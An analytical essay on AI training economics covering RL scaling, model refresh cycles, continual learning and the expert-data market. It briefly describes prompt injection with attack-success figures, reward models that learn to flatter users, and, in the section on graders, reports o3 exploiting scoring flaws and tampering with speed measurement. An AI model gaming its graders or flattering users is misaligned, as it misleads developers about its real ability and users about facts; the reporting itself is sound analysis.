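Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found smoother scaling outside language models, in networks trained to play games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* rates each network by Elo, the chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a network with ten times the compute would win about four times in five. The law fitted to small runs still held at 100 times the compute. Raw game scores were much harder to predict, and in one game the best network size fell for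 a while before rising again. For that reason, Zheng and colleagues doubt that such laws exist for every RL environment.

Meta published curves for Muse Spark, a model in commercial use. Its success on training tasks rose with the logarithm of RL steps, whether it had one attempt or 16. This supports Amodei on the shape of the curve, though progress is easiest to see on tasks the model practises on. Meta also counted steps rather than compute, and if attempts grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, later steps took more compute than earlier ones.

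### What the 2026 results can settle

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, though progress should slow if low-cost increases in RL compute were driving it and have run out. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would gain three factors of ten a year. Once RL takes half of the training budget, it can't outgrow the whole budget for long. If it grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for frontier training compute, it would gain only 0.7 factors of ten. If each factor of ten adds the same amount of progress, RL's yearly contribution would fall by more than three-quarters.

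The index shows no such slowdown so far, but it may be too early to see one. Ord allowed for up to 100 times more RL beyond GPT-5. At the old pace, that increase would take eight months, so the easy gains would end around April 2026. A trend fitted to two years of data would barely reflect a change in the last few months.

The index also doesn't show how much compute each gain took. Suppose a developer's best model gains 14 points in each of two years. If its training run takes 10 units of compute in the first year and 50 in the second, the compute used per point rises from 0.7 units to 3.6. If better methods keep the run at 10 units, compute per point stays at 0.7. The chart looks the same in both cases, and Ord and Amodei could both expect a steady rise as long as companies keep multiplying their compute.

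Longer answers also make it harder to tell how much models gain from more RL compute. A model can score higher after RL because it does better with the same number of tokens or because it writes more of them. The first kind of gain raises demand for training compute, while the second makes every use more expensive. Separating them would require each model's RL compute and its scores at a fixed number of tokens, but the leading companies keep their RL compute figures private.

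## Must models be retrained to stay current?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills, but it teaches little about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Outdated knowledge is one of five reasons a developer might train again, and only some of those reasons call for a new pretraining run.

| Reason to train again | What it usually takes |
|---|---|
| Facts after the cutoff | Continued pretraining on recent text, or a search when someone asks |
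| New skills | Post-training, mostly RL |
| A larger or better design | A new pretraining run |
| Repair of faults | Post-training |
| Lower running cost | Pretraining a smaller model, often with help from distillation |

A larger or differently built network usually has to be trained from scratch, because the old parameters do not fit it. Running costs can fall without any training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent rewrote the rules for spreading requests across chips, which raised token generation speed by more than 20 per cent. But a new model can save more. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5, released by Anthropic a few weeks earlier, and better at many tasks.

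One fault is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model may follow. On one benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 per cent against Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic (2026). Post-training is the usual remedy, but Haiku 5.5 also had its own pretraining, so these figures do not isolate the effect of post-training.

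### The release sequences of 2026

Anthropic released at least 12 Claude models between February and November 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under a year, with four versions in between. Rivals push each other along: GPT-5.5 appeared a week after Anthropic's latest model, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) points out. Knowledge cutoffs moved less often than the models changed:

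| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2025 |
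| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and *Models overview*. The earlier release dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. The cutoff for Astra comes from OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The cutoffs for the other OpenAI models come from Box, which offers the models to its customers, and from two unofficial lists, AI News Today and baeseokjae (2026).

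Neither company says which of its models share a base, meaning the same pretrained model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes its claim in the title. DataNorth's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5* attributes that claim to OpenAI and adds that versions 5.1 to 5.4 were refinements of one base. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the shared base, and its announcement concentrates on test scores and speed. If DataNorth is right, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2's knowledge to August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out, by training an already pretrained model on recent text. For Astra, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests a new base.

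Anthropic says only that it pretrained Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and then did substantial post-training on each. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out six weeks apart with the same cutoff, so they could well share a base model. But a shared cutoff is weak evidence of a shared base. The four current Claude models all have a June 2026 cutoff, yet Fable 5.2 costs up to 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so those two are almost certainly different sizes. More likely, Anthropic prepares one collection of text and trains several models on it.

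Opus 5 came out only about two months after its knowledge cutoff. Amodei has said that pretraining alone can last months, and post-training and testing come after that. Anthropic therefore probably adds recent text near the end of a run or in a later round of training. A developer that does this can keep releasing models with fairly recent knowledge while it postpones its next big pretraining run. Anthropic has postponed its own until January.

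### How knowledge goes out of date

*TimeLMs* (2022), the oldest of the experiments on how models age, used small models trained on tweets. The model trained on data up to early 2020 was 13.68 per cent worse at predicting tweets from late 2021 than tweets from its own period.

Knowledge of events fades less evenly. *TiEBe* (2025) asked models about notable world events and found fairly stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022, but most models refused far more often to answer questions about later events. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) turned daily news into questions and found that accuracy fell over time in every model. The fall became steeper around September 2021, GPT-3.5's cutoff, but it did so in the other models too, so cutoffs can't be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that websites blocking crawlers after ChatGPT's release may have left less recent text to train on.

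Any training set contains relatively little about the months just before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. If a country holds an election a month before the cutoff, the first reports will be in the training data, but the later analyses, biographies and reference pages that repeat the result won't be. This is presumably why Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and one for the end of its reliable knowledge.

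### Why new training overwrites old abilities

If a developer trained a finished model only on last month's news, the model would lose much of what it had learned. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Training a model on new facts can make it forget old ones because facts share parameters. Suppose a model has just two parameters, x and y, both starting at 0. Its answer to question A is x + y, which should be 10, and its answer to question B is x, which should be 2. Training on A alone raises both parameters to 5. Training on B then lowers x to 2, and the answer to A drops to 7. If the developer had mixed the two questions, training would have settled on x = 2 and y = 8, which gets both right, so the model lost the answer to A because of the order of training, not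 a lack of room.

Ordinary pretraining mixes text of every kind throughout the run, which keeps the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Post-training comes last, so if the developer then trains the model on more text, it may also lose the skills it learned in post-training.

### Continued training

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that mixing even a small share of old data in with the new greatly reduces forgetting, although models still need billions of tokens to learn new facts this way. In *TimeLMs*, a model that received new tweets every quarter showed no meaningful forgetting. A model trained on the whole period at once was generally better, especially on tweets from early 2020, but the quarterly model did slightly better on the latest tweets.

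Continued pretraining need not take much compute. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on another 1 trillion tokens of new and old text, it would use about 3 per cent of the compute of the original 33-trillion-token run. Repeating the post-training may take more. If a model's RL took as much compute as its pretraining, a refresh that added 3 per cent more pretraining and repeated all the RL would take just over half the compute of the first version. Keeping a model current therefore takes more compute as RL grows, unless developers find a way to carry over the skills learned through RL.

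### Writing single facts into a model

A developer could instead change only the outdated facts. Tests of such editing usually apply many changes at once and check whether the model can recall or rephrase them. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, writing 20 invented facts one after another into a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model had to use each fact as well as repeat it, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

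After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first 19:

| How the team trained each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on answers written in advance by the model with the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the model wrote as it learned | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

The varied examples reworded the fact, asked questions about it, and described its consequences. They also helped the model use a newly learned fact. Models trained on the repeated statement could often state the fact but not apply it, and their scores rose by 26 to 28 points when a bare statement of the fact was marked as correct. With varied examples, scores rose by 3 to 4 points.

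Whether the model retained an early fact depended mostly on how the team trained it on later ones. In a second experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten more. When they taught the ten through repeated statements, the model answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the first fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. When they used varied examples for the ten, it answered 44 to 48 per cent correctly. Forcing successive updates to change the parameters in different directions barely helped.

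Models kept traces of the forgotten facts that they could no longer use in their answers. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. Training had raised the probability the model gave to the statement of that fact, and in the median case 69 per cent of that increase remained.

Teaching a model new facts would take little text. At 50 tokens per example, 24 examples for each of a million facts come to 1.2 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining text. The obstacle is accuracy, as fewer than half the answers were right after training on only 20 facts. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, and the team mixed in no old text, so real updates might work better, but they would also involve far more than 20 facts.

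### Searching at the time of the question

In the same study, the unmodified model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when its prompt included the relevant fact, compared with 4 per cent without it. Those two figures come from more generous marking than the 46 per cent, so they are not strictly comparable with it, but the gap between 91 and 46 is very wide. The 91 per cent is also a best case for search, because the researchers supplied exactly the right fact. A real search may return the wrong page, or several that disagree.

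Search moves compute from training to use. Reading 10,000 tokens of search results takes V4-Pro about 10¹⁵ FLOP. If a refresh that included post-training took 10²⁵ FLOP, the same compute would cover 10 billion searches, or 300 days at 33 million a day. Even a refreshed model would need to look up anything that happened last week. For news, then, search takes less compute and is more accurate. It helps less with knowledge that shapes how a model approaches a task, such as a new programming style, because the model has to know enough to look for it.

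### The argument about continual learning

Search gives a model facts, but people also get better at a job by doing it. A model with the same ability, called continual learning, would keep changing its parameters and improving as it worked. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that because models lack this ability, companies have to build in skills one at a time, and that their spending on this work suggests they do not expect models to gain the ability soon.

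Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He accepts that teaching common tools once, for everyone, makes sense, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills particular to one company.

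In an early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei replied that broad training and the context window, both of which companies already have, "may just be enough". The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the model can pick up a pattern from examples within it without any change to its parameters. Amodei said a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He gave the example of coding, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code but the model reads it all in one go. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the code itself contains what a worker needs to know.

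Patel and Amodei both have a point, depending on the job. A long context can replace months of experience when the relevant knowledge is written down, but someone first has to record things like a manager's tastes or a particular client's habits. Context length is also a limit. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words each working day would take in about 3.3 million tokens in six months, more than three times what current Claude models accept. Patel also noted that people see models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei blamed this on companies serving longer contexts than they train on, and called it an engineering problem.

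Patel developed his case in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, arguing that RL works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel, which is impossible with a court case or an election. His first example, using a computer, is already weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in about half the time per task. Patel had expected progress there once companies could build copies of common applications for models to practise on. His argument is stronger for work that has no such practice copies.

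He also thinks companies are wasting what they could learn from the use of their models. By his figures, 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's compute goes to inference, and none of it improves the model.

Forecasts for continual learning differ widely. In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Amodei saw a good chance of this within a year or two. Patel expects companies to release partial versions soon but thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years, and Sutskever sides with him. In November 2026 all of Anthropic's current models still had fixed knowledge cutoffs, so Douglas's forecast looks too early.

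### Attempts to supply it

Most methods for reducing forgetting replay old data, limit how much the parameters that matter most for old tasks can change, or add new parameters for new tasks. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes Nested Learning, a different approach from Google in which some parts of a network change quickly, others slowly, and the deepest hardly at all. Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard Transformer. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the results did not solve forgetting.

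Several papers try to reduce how much existing models forget when they are updated. *MixSD* (2026) traces part of the forgetting to training on text unlike what the model would write, so it has the model help write its own training examples. The method worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether it would work on much larger ones. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) freezes the parameters for which learning the new facts would damage the old ones. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) first trains a model on new facts, then uses RL on a varied set of problems to teach it to reason with those facts.

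Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik note that engineers currently have to collect data and rebuild a model when conditions change. Their March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, proposes a system with one component that learns by watching, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each.

### What a solution would change

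A model that could learn safely from its own work would need retraining less often to add new facts, and perhaps to add some skills or fix some faults. But a developer that wanted a larger network would still have to pretrain one.

Training would also shift to when the model is in use, and could take a lot of compute. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as producing it. If a company that spends half its compute on serving customers also trained on every token it served, its total compute would rise to 2.5 times its current level. Training on one token in a hundred would add only 1.5 per cent. The extra compute therefore depends on how well a developer can pick out the few exchanges worth learning from. The Qwen3 experiments suggest that the developer would also have to generate many variations of each.

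Patel reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that copies of a model could learn different jobs and periodically pass what they learn back to a central model through distillation. Training would then happen in regular batches instead of one large run, and training compute would grow with the number of customers.

Changing a model in use can also make it harder to rely on. Goodhart notes that companies trust today's models partly because their parameters stay fixed, so what worked yesterday works today, whereas a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. A developer would have to test each update for lost abilities and new faults before relying on it. Weekly updates would mean 52 rounds of testing a year, while Anthropic released about a dozen models in 2026.

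## Can AI take over the labelling?

Until models can learn on the job, developers have to teach them each new kind of work in advance, and people still write much of the teaching material. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine* in The Verge, put the cost to frontier developers in the billions of dollars. AI already does part of this work. How that affects demand depends on whether we measure demand by hours worked, price per hour or total spending. A developer that replaces a thousand hours at $20 with a hundred hours at $250 buys a tenth of the hours but spends 25% more.

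### From tags to ratings

The early work was simple tagging. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, earned pennies for labelling pictures of cats and dogs. Scale AI later hired people around the world to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars.

Even simple labels could be wrong. In 2022 Surge AI, now one of Scale's main rivals, relabelled a Google collection of Reddit posts and claimed that 30 per cent of the original labels were badly wrong, according to Contrary Research. Workers in India had marked a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's as an expression of love. Surge had a reason to find fault, because it sells careful labelling.

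After ChatGPT's release in 2022, chatbot developers wanted ratings more than tags. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses raters' choices between answers to train a reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. The usual formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that the rater will prefer A. The loss, calculated as in pretraining, is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. If the rater picks B, training then narrows or reverses the gap between the scores of similar answers. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, so a limited number of ratings can guide a much larger amount of practice.

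The reward model learns whatever the preferred answers have in common, including habits that only please the rater. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of a chatbot that learns to compliment the user's point instead of checking facts against reliable sources. Expert raters helped less than developers had hoped, because the answers often sounded more expert without becoming reliable. Dzieza writes in a 2026 feature, excerpted by beSpacific, that worries about a plateau in this kind of training had begun to spread a little over a year earlier.

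### One rubric

Developers turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One question in HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, is about an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. OpenAI recruited 262 doctors to write the test, which has 5,000 conversations and nearly 50,000 criteria.

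In training, a grader model reads each answer, marks every criterion as met or missed, and adds up the points. Suppose the 19 criteria are worth 100 points, with 15 for CPR, 10 for the defibrillator and 15 for calling an ambulance. An answer that mentions only CPR and the defibrillator scores 25, and one that adds the ambulance scores 40. Training can favour the second answer even though both are incomplete. A maths problem marked only right or wrong gives no partial credit, so rubrics provide more information about each attempt.

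People who write rubrics told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. Pay depends on the profession. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws partly on Fast Company. At those rates, a doctor would earn $1,100 to $2,500 for ten hours' work. Contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg, so the developer would pay about $1,600 to $4,200 for the rubric.

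People in the trade say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or 500 people working full time for a year. Based on Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour, the bill would be about $167 million. Some rubrics are surely quicker to write, so this estimate is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

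Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, explains why the orders are so large. For consulting, he would list every industry that consultants serve, every type of consulting in each industry, and every type of report for each type of consulting. With 20 industries, 10 types of consulting and 15 types of report, that makes 3,000 categories, for which rubrics must then be written.

### One environment

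Many jobs involve using software, which a model can't learn from rubrics for written answers. Developers therefore buy RL environments, in which a model practises on a copy of the software. Contrary Research describes one for a customer-service agent, with a ticket system, past customer conversations, help articles and rules for passing a case to someone senior. An automatic grader scores how well the model resolved each ticket.

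Engineers build the system, and people who know the job fill it with realistic customers and problems. In one ticket, a customer might ask for a refund on a late order. The grader could check that the model opened the right order, refunded the right amount, got approval if the rules required it, and replied to the customer. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, says checking more than one action is important because a model can reach the last step in the wrong way.

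Suppose engineers spend 320 hours on the software at $100 an hour, and support workers write 500 tickets with their checks at four hours each, for $31 an hour, the average pay for AI trainers. Pay comes to $94,000, of which $62,000 is for the tickets. If contractors receive two-thirds of the bill, the environment costs the developer about $141,000, or $282 a ticket. These quantities are invented to show how the cost changes with the job. If lawyers replaced the support workers, at $100 an hour and ten hours a task, pay would rise to $532,000. The software would account for only 6 per cent of that, so an AI system that wrote all the software would save very little.

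Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a single year, according to Contrary Research. That would be only about 6 per cent of the company's annual spending on compute and infrastructure, based on its rate in the first half of 2026.

### The market in 2026

Most data companies quote gross annualised revenue, which is the latest month's billings multiplied by twelve, without subtracting contractors' pay. Foody claimed in November 2026 that Mercor had billed $250 million in its latest month, or $3 billion annualised, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

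| Company | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion a year (November 2026) | $500 million (September 2025) | the chief executive's claims |
| Handshake, AI training only | nearly $1 billion a year (2026) | $550 million (January 2026) | people familiar with its finances |
| micro1 | $500 million a year (August 2026) | $100 million (eight months earlier) | a person familiar with its finances |
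| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (all of 2024) | | company revenue, with nothing newer published |
| Scale AI | $870 million (all of 2024) | | reported revenue |

The Handshake figures come from The Information, and the micro1 figures come from Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch. micro1's net revenue was only $150 million to $200 million a year.

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes financial documents that put the company's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, twice as much as a year earlier.

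Adding up these revenues would not give total spending, because data companies also buy from each other. Early in 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, so both companies may have counted some of the same money as sales. Investors and insiders gave The Verge a rough estimate that AI developers' spending on data in 2025 was more than $10 billion, most of it from about five companies. Contrary Research suggests a market of $35 billion to $70 billion for 2026, but that range relies on a claim by the head of Turing, which sells data, that AI companies spend 10 to 20 per cent as much on data as on compute. Conventional market reports put data labelling at only $2.6 billion in 2026, less than Mercor alone claims to bill in a year, so they must miss most of what frontier developers spend.

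A data company's revenue can collapse even when demand is strong, because its few customers can switch suppliers quickly. OpenAI, Google and others left Scale after Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight. The Australian company Appen, which earned 80 per cent of its revenue from five clients, lost 97 per cent of its market value after 2020. Cohere dropped Surge in 2023 and moved its annotation in-house. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible, which suggests it still wanted to buy data.

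### More hours at higher pay

Mercor's own figures, as given by Contrary Research and Dagens PS, make it possible to separate hours from prices:

| | October 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to contractors each day | over $1.5 million | over $4 million | 2.7 times |
| Average pay per hour | $85 | $111 | 1.3 times |
| Hours worked each day (pay divided by hourly rate) | about 17,600 | about 36,000 | 2.0 times |

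Spending on experts grew mainly because they worked more hours, and partly because their pay rose. Foody has also put the average rate at about $125, which would lower the September figure to 32,000 hours. Either way the workforce is small, since even 36,000 hours is only 4,500 eight-hour days, although Mercor claims more than 100,000 experts in its network. Foody also claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, which, if true, would give him good reason to raise pay further.

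Mercor's figures may not be typical of the industry, because it pays far more than average. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour. Some workers get much less. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in April 2026 that a company had advertised €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

Some companies have cut generalist annotators while hiring specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 generalists and planned to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. Dzieza's 2026 feature, summarised by Longreads, describes specialist work as precarious too, with companies designing it to extract one profession's expertise before they move on to the next. Generalists have found new work in robotics, where micro1 pays hundreds of people to record themselves handling objects at home.

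### What AI feedback replaces

In 2022 Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai showed how AI could replace part of the rating work, with a method called Constitutional AI. They wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. About 183,000 of these choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, but the team still used about 135,000 human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful.

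Google researchers led by Harrison Lee then compared the two kinds of feedback directly, in a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained similar models on human or AI ratings and asked people to judge the results:

| Task and measure | Trained on human ratings | Trained on AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often judges preferred them to those of a model with only supervised training | 73% | 71% |
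| Helpful conversation: the same measure | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: share of answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When judges compared summaries from the two models, they preferred each model's half the time. The team estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ratings. But ordinary raters can judge a summary or a rude reply, so the results are only weak evidence about legal or medical work. The AI rater had also learned from human writing and instructions, so its ratings still depended partly on human work.

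Developers don't need any ratings to train a model on problems with known answers, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero. People only have to supply the problems and checkers once.

Grader models extend automatic scoring to answers marked against rubrics. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks better than the average doctor's did on five of seven themes. People could not do this marking at the scale RL needs. If a developer makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 rubrics and goes through the set ten times, it has 16 million answers to mark. At ten minutes each, that would take people 2.7 million hours and cost about $300 million at Mercor's average rate.

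Grader models do far more marking than any company would have paid people to do. This made it worthwhile to buy rubrics in bulk, which increased demand for the experts who write them.

Models are also starting to write the tasks. Contrary Research reports that Meta relied heavily on AI to create and label data for Llama 4, without Surge's workers. According to Inc. Russia, micro1 now generates some data automatically, such as descriptions of videos, and can sell the same dataset to several customers at a gross margin of 80 to 90 per cent. Reselling a dataset needs no extra human work. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports Foody's statement that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude its contractors' pay, which is far larger.

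Mercor's forecasts suggest that human work will take a smaller share of each dollar it bills. Its gross margin was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56 per cent by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises The Information's report. Contractors could then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar billed, down from about 67 cents. Their total pay would fall by a third if billings stayed level, but rise by about 30 per cent if billings doubled. A company raising money may be optimistic about its margins, but the forecast still runs against the claim that AI will only ever need more human work.

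### Graders that models can fool

When a model fools an automatic grader, the effect on training is larger on harder tasks. Suppose a model cannot do a task, but one of its 16 attempts tricks the grader into giving full marks. Training scores each attempt relative to the average, here 1/16, so the cheating attempt counts for +0.94 and each honest failure for −0.06, which reinforces the trick. On an easier task that the model solved honestly in eight of the other attempts, the same trick would count for only about +0.44.

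Models do find such tricks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In some attempts, it tampered with how the test measured its program's speed. o3 is an old model now, and developers have worked on the problem since, but each repair usually requires someone to think of more checks.

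An AI grader can also share the blind spots of the model it is marking, especially if one company trained both. A lawyer who reads a sample of the answers may notice that a cited case does not exist, but a grader that treats the case as real will miss the error. Surge and Anthropic researchers have tried a compromise in which an AI helps a person evaluate another AI. If this works, people would need less time to check each answer.

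### Work without a clear right answer

Data companies say software engineering is the largest field for expert data, followed by finance and consulting. Law is also popular, but legal work is harder to verify. There is no general test of whether a legal brief is good, because its quality depends on the client, the judge and the other side's case. Two good lawyers may write different rubrics for the same brief, and a model trained on one rubric learns that lawyer's preferences.

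Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, doubts that more criteria will solve this. She told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single reward and works poorly with values that conflict but need to coexist, and that it "may need a very different paradigm". If she is right, experts could write rubrics for years with disappointing results, and developers would eventually stop paying for them. Her objection is a reason to doubt both that AI can take over the judging and that human rubrics will stay worth their price.

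### When models master the old tasks

As models improve, they solve existing problems, so developers need harder ones. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge. Dagens PS reports that he comes up with problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and sees the answer within half an hour.

Experts spend some of their time writing problems that the model turns out to solve, which raises the cost of each usable one. If an expert takes two hours to write a problem and the model fails on half of them, each usable problem takes four hours and costs $444 at Mercor's average rate. If the model fails on only one in ten, a usable problem takes 20 hours and costs $2,220. A developer could respond by buying fewer problems or by spending more. Once no expert can write a problem that the model fails, demand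 for expert-written problems in that field ends.

The number of such fields depends on how well training in one carries over to others. In *Feeding the machine*, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said that if AI companies are right about general intelligence, their need for human data should fall as performance rises. Instead, he said, they were spending more than ever, and the gains were coming from data made for narrower and narrower uses. He predicted that good human data in each field would become the main bottleneck on progress. Foody agrees that reinforcement learning generalises only to a limited extent, but he has a commercial interest in that view because he sells the data that would fill the gaps.

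The rising spending is also consistent with Amodei's reply that training on many kinds of task will start to generalise, as pretraining did. A company that expected this would buy data for many kinds of task now and much less once the training generalised. The 2026 revenue figures show that this hasn't yet worked well enough for developers to cut back, but they can't show whether it will.

### Buyers outside the frontier

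Frontier developers could buy less labelling while other companies buy more. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, because every job will need its own agents. He expects companies to start from an open model and post-train it on their own work. Mercor says it has more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year ago.

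So far this is mostly a forecast, because much of Mercor's revenue comes from model builders. The company told investors that AI startups and large companies would together bring in more revenue than model builders by 2028, and that model builders' share would fall below a third by 2030. If other customers supplied two-thirds of Mercor's sales by then, sales to model builders could halve from today's pace of roughly $2.7 billion a year and Mercor's total sales would still be about $4 billion a year.

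Some of these buyers want people to label data, which is the oldest kind of data work. In 2024 Eight Sleep, which makes smart mattresses, wanted its beds to detect snoring. Existing models detected it poorly, so the company hired Centaur AI, a data firm that mostly serves medical institutions. Centaur got more than 50,000 people to label recordings of snores.

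## Is compute saved in training spent elsewhere?

A developer that trains with fewer chip-hours, or replaces paid raters with software, can cut its budget or spend the savings on other work. Compute is easy to redirect, because a developer can use the same chips to train a model today and serve customers tomorrow. Using less compute for final training runs would also reduce the total only modestly, since developers use most of their compute for other things.

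### Final runs and the research around them

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The rest of their spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

| Company | Research compute | Period | Share spent on final runs |
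|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu started from each model's training FLOP:

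cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

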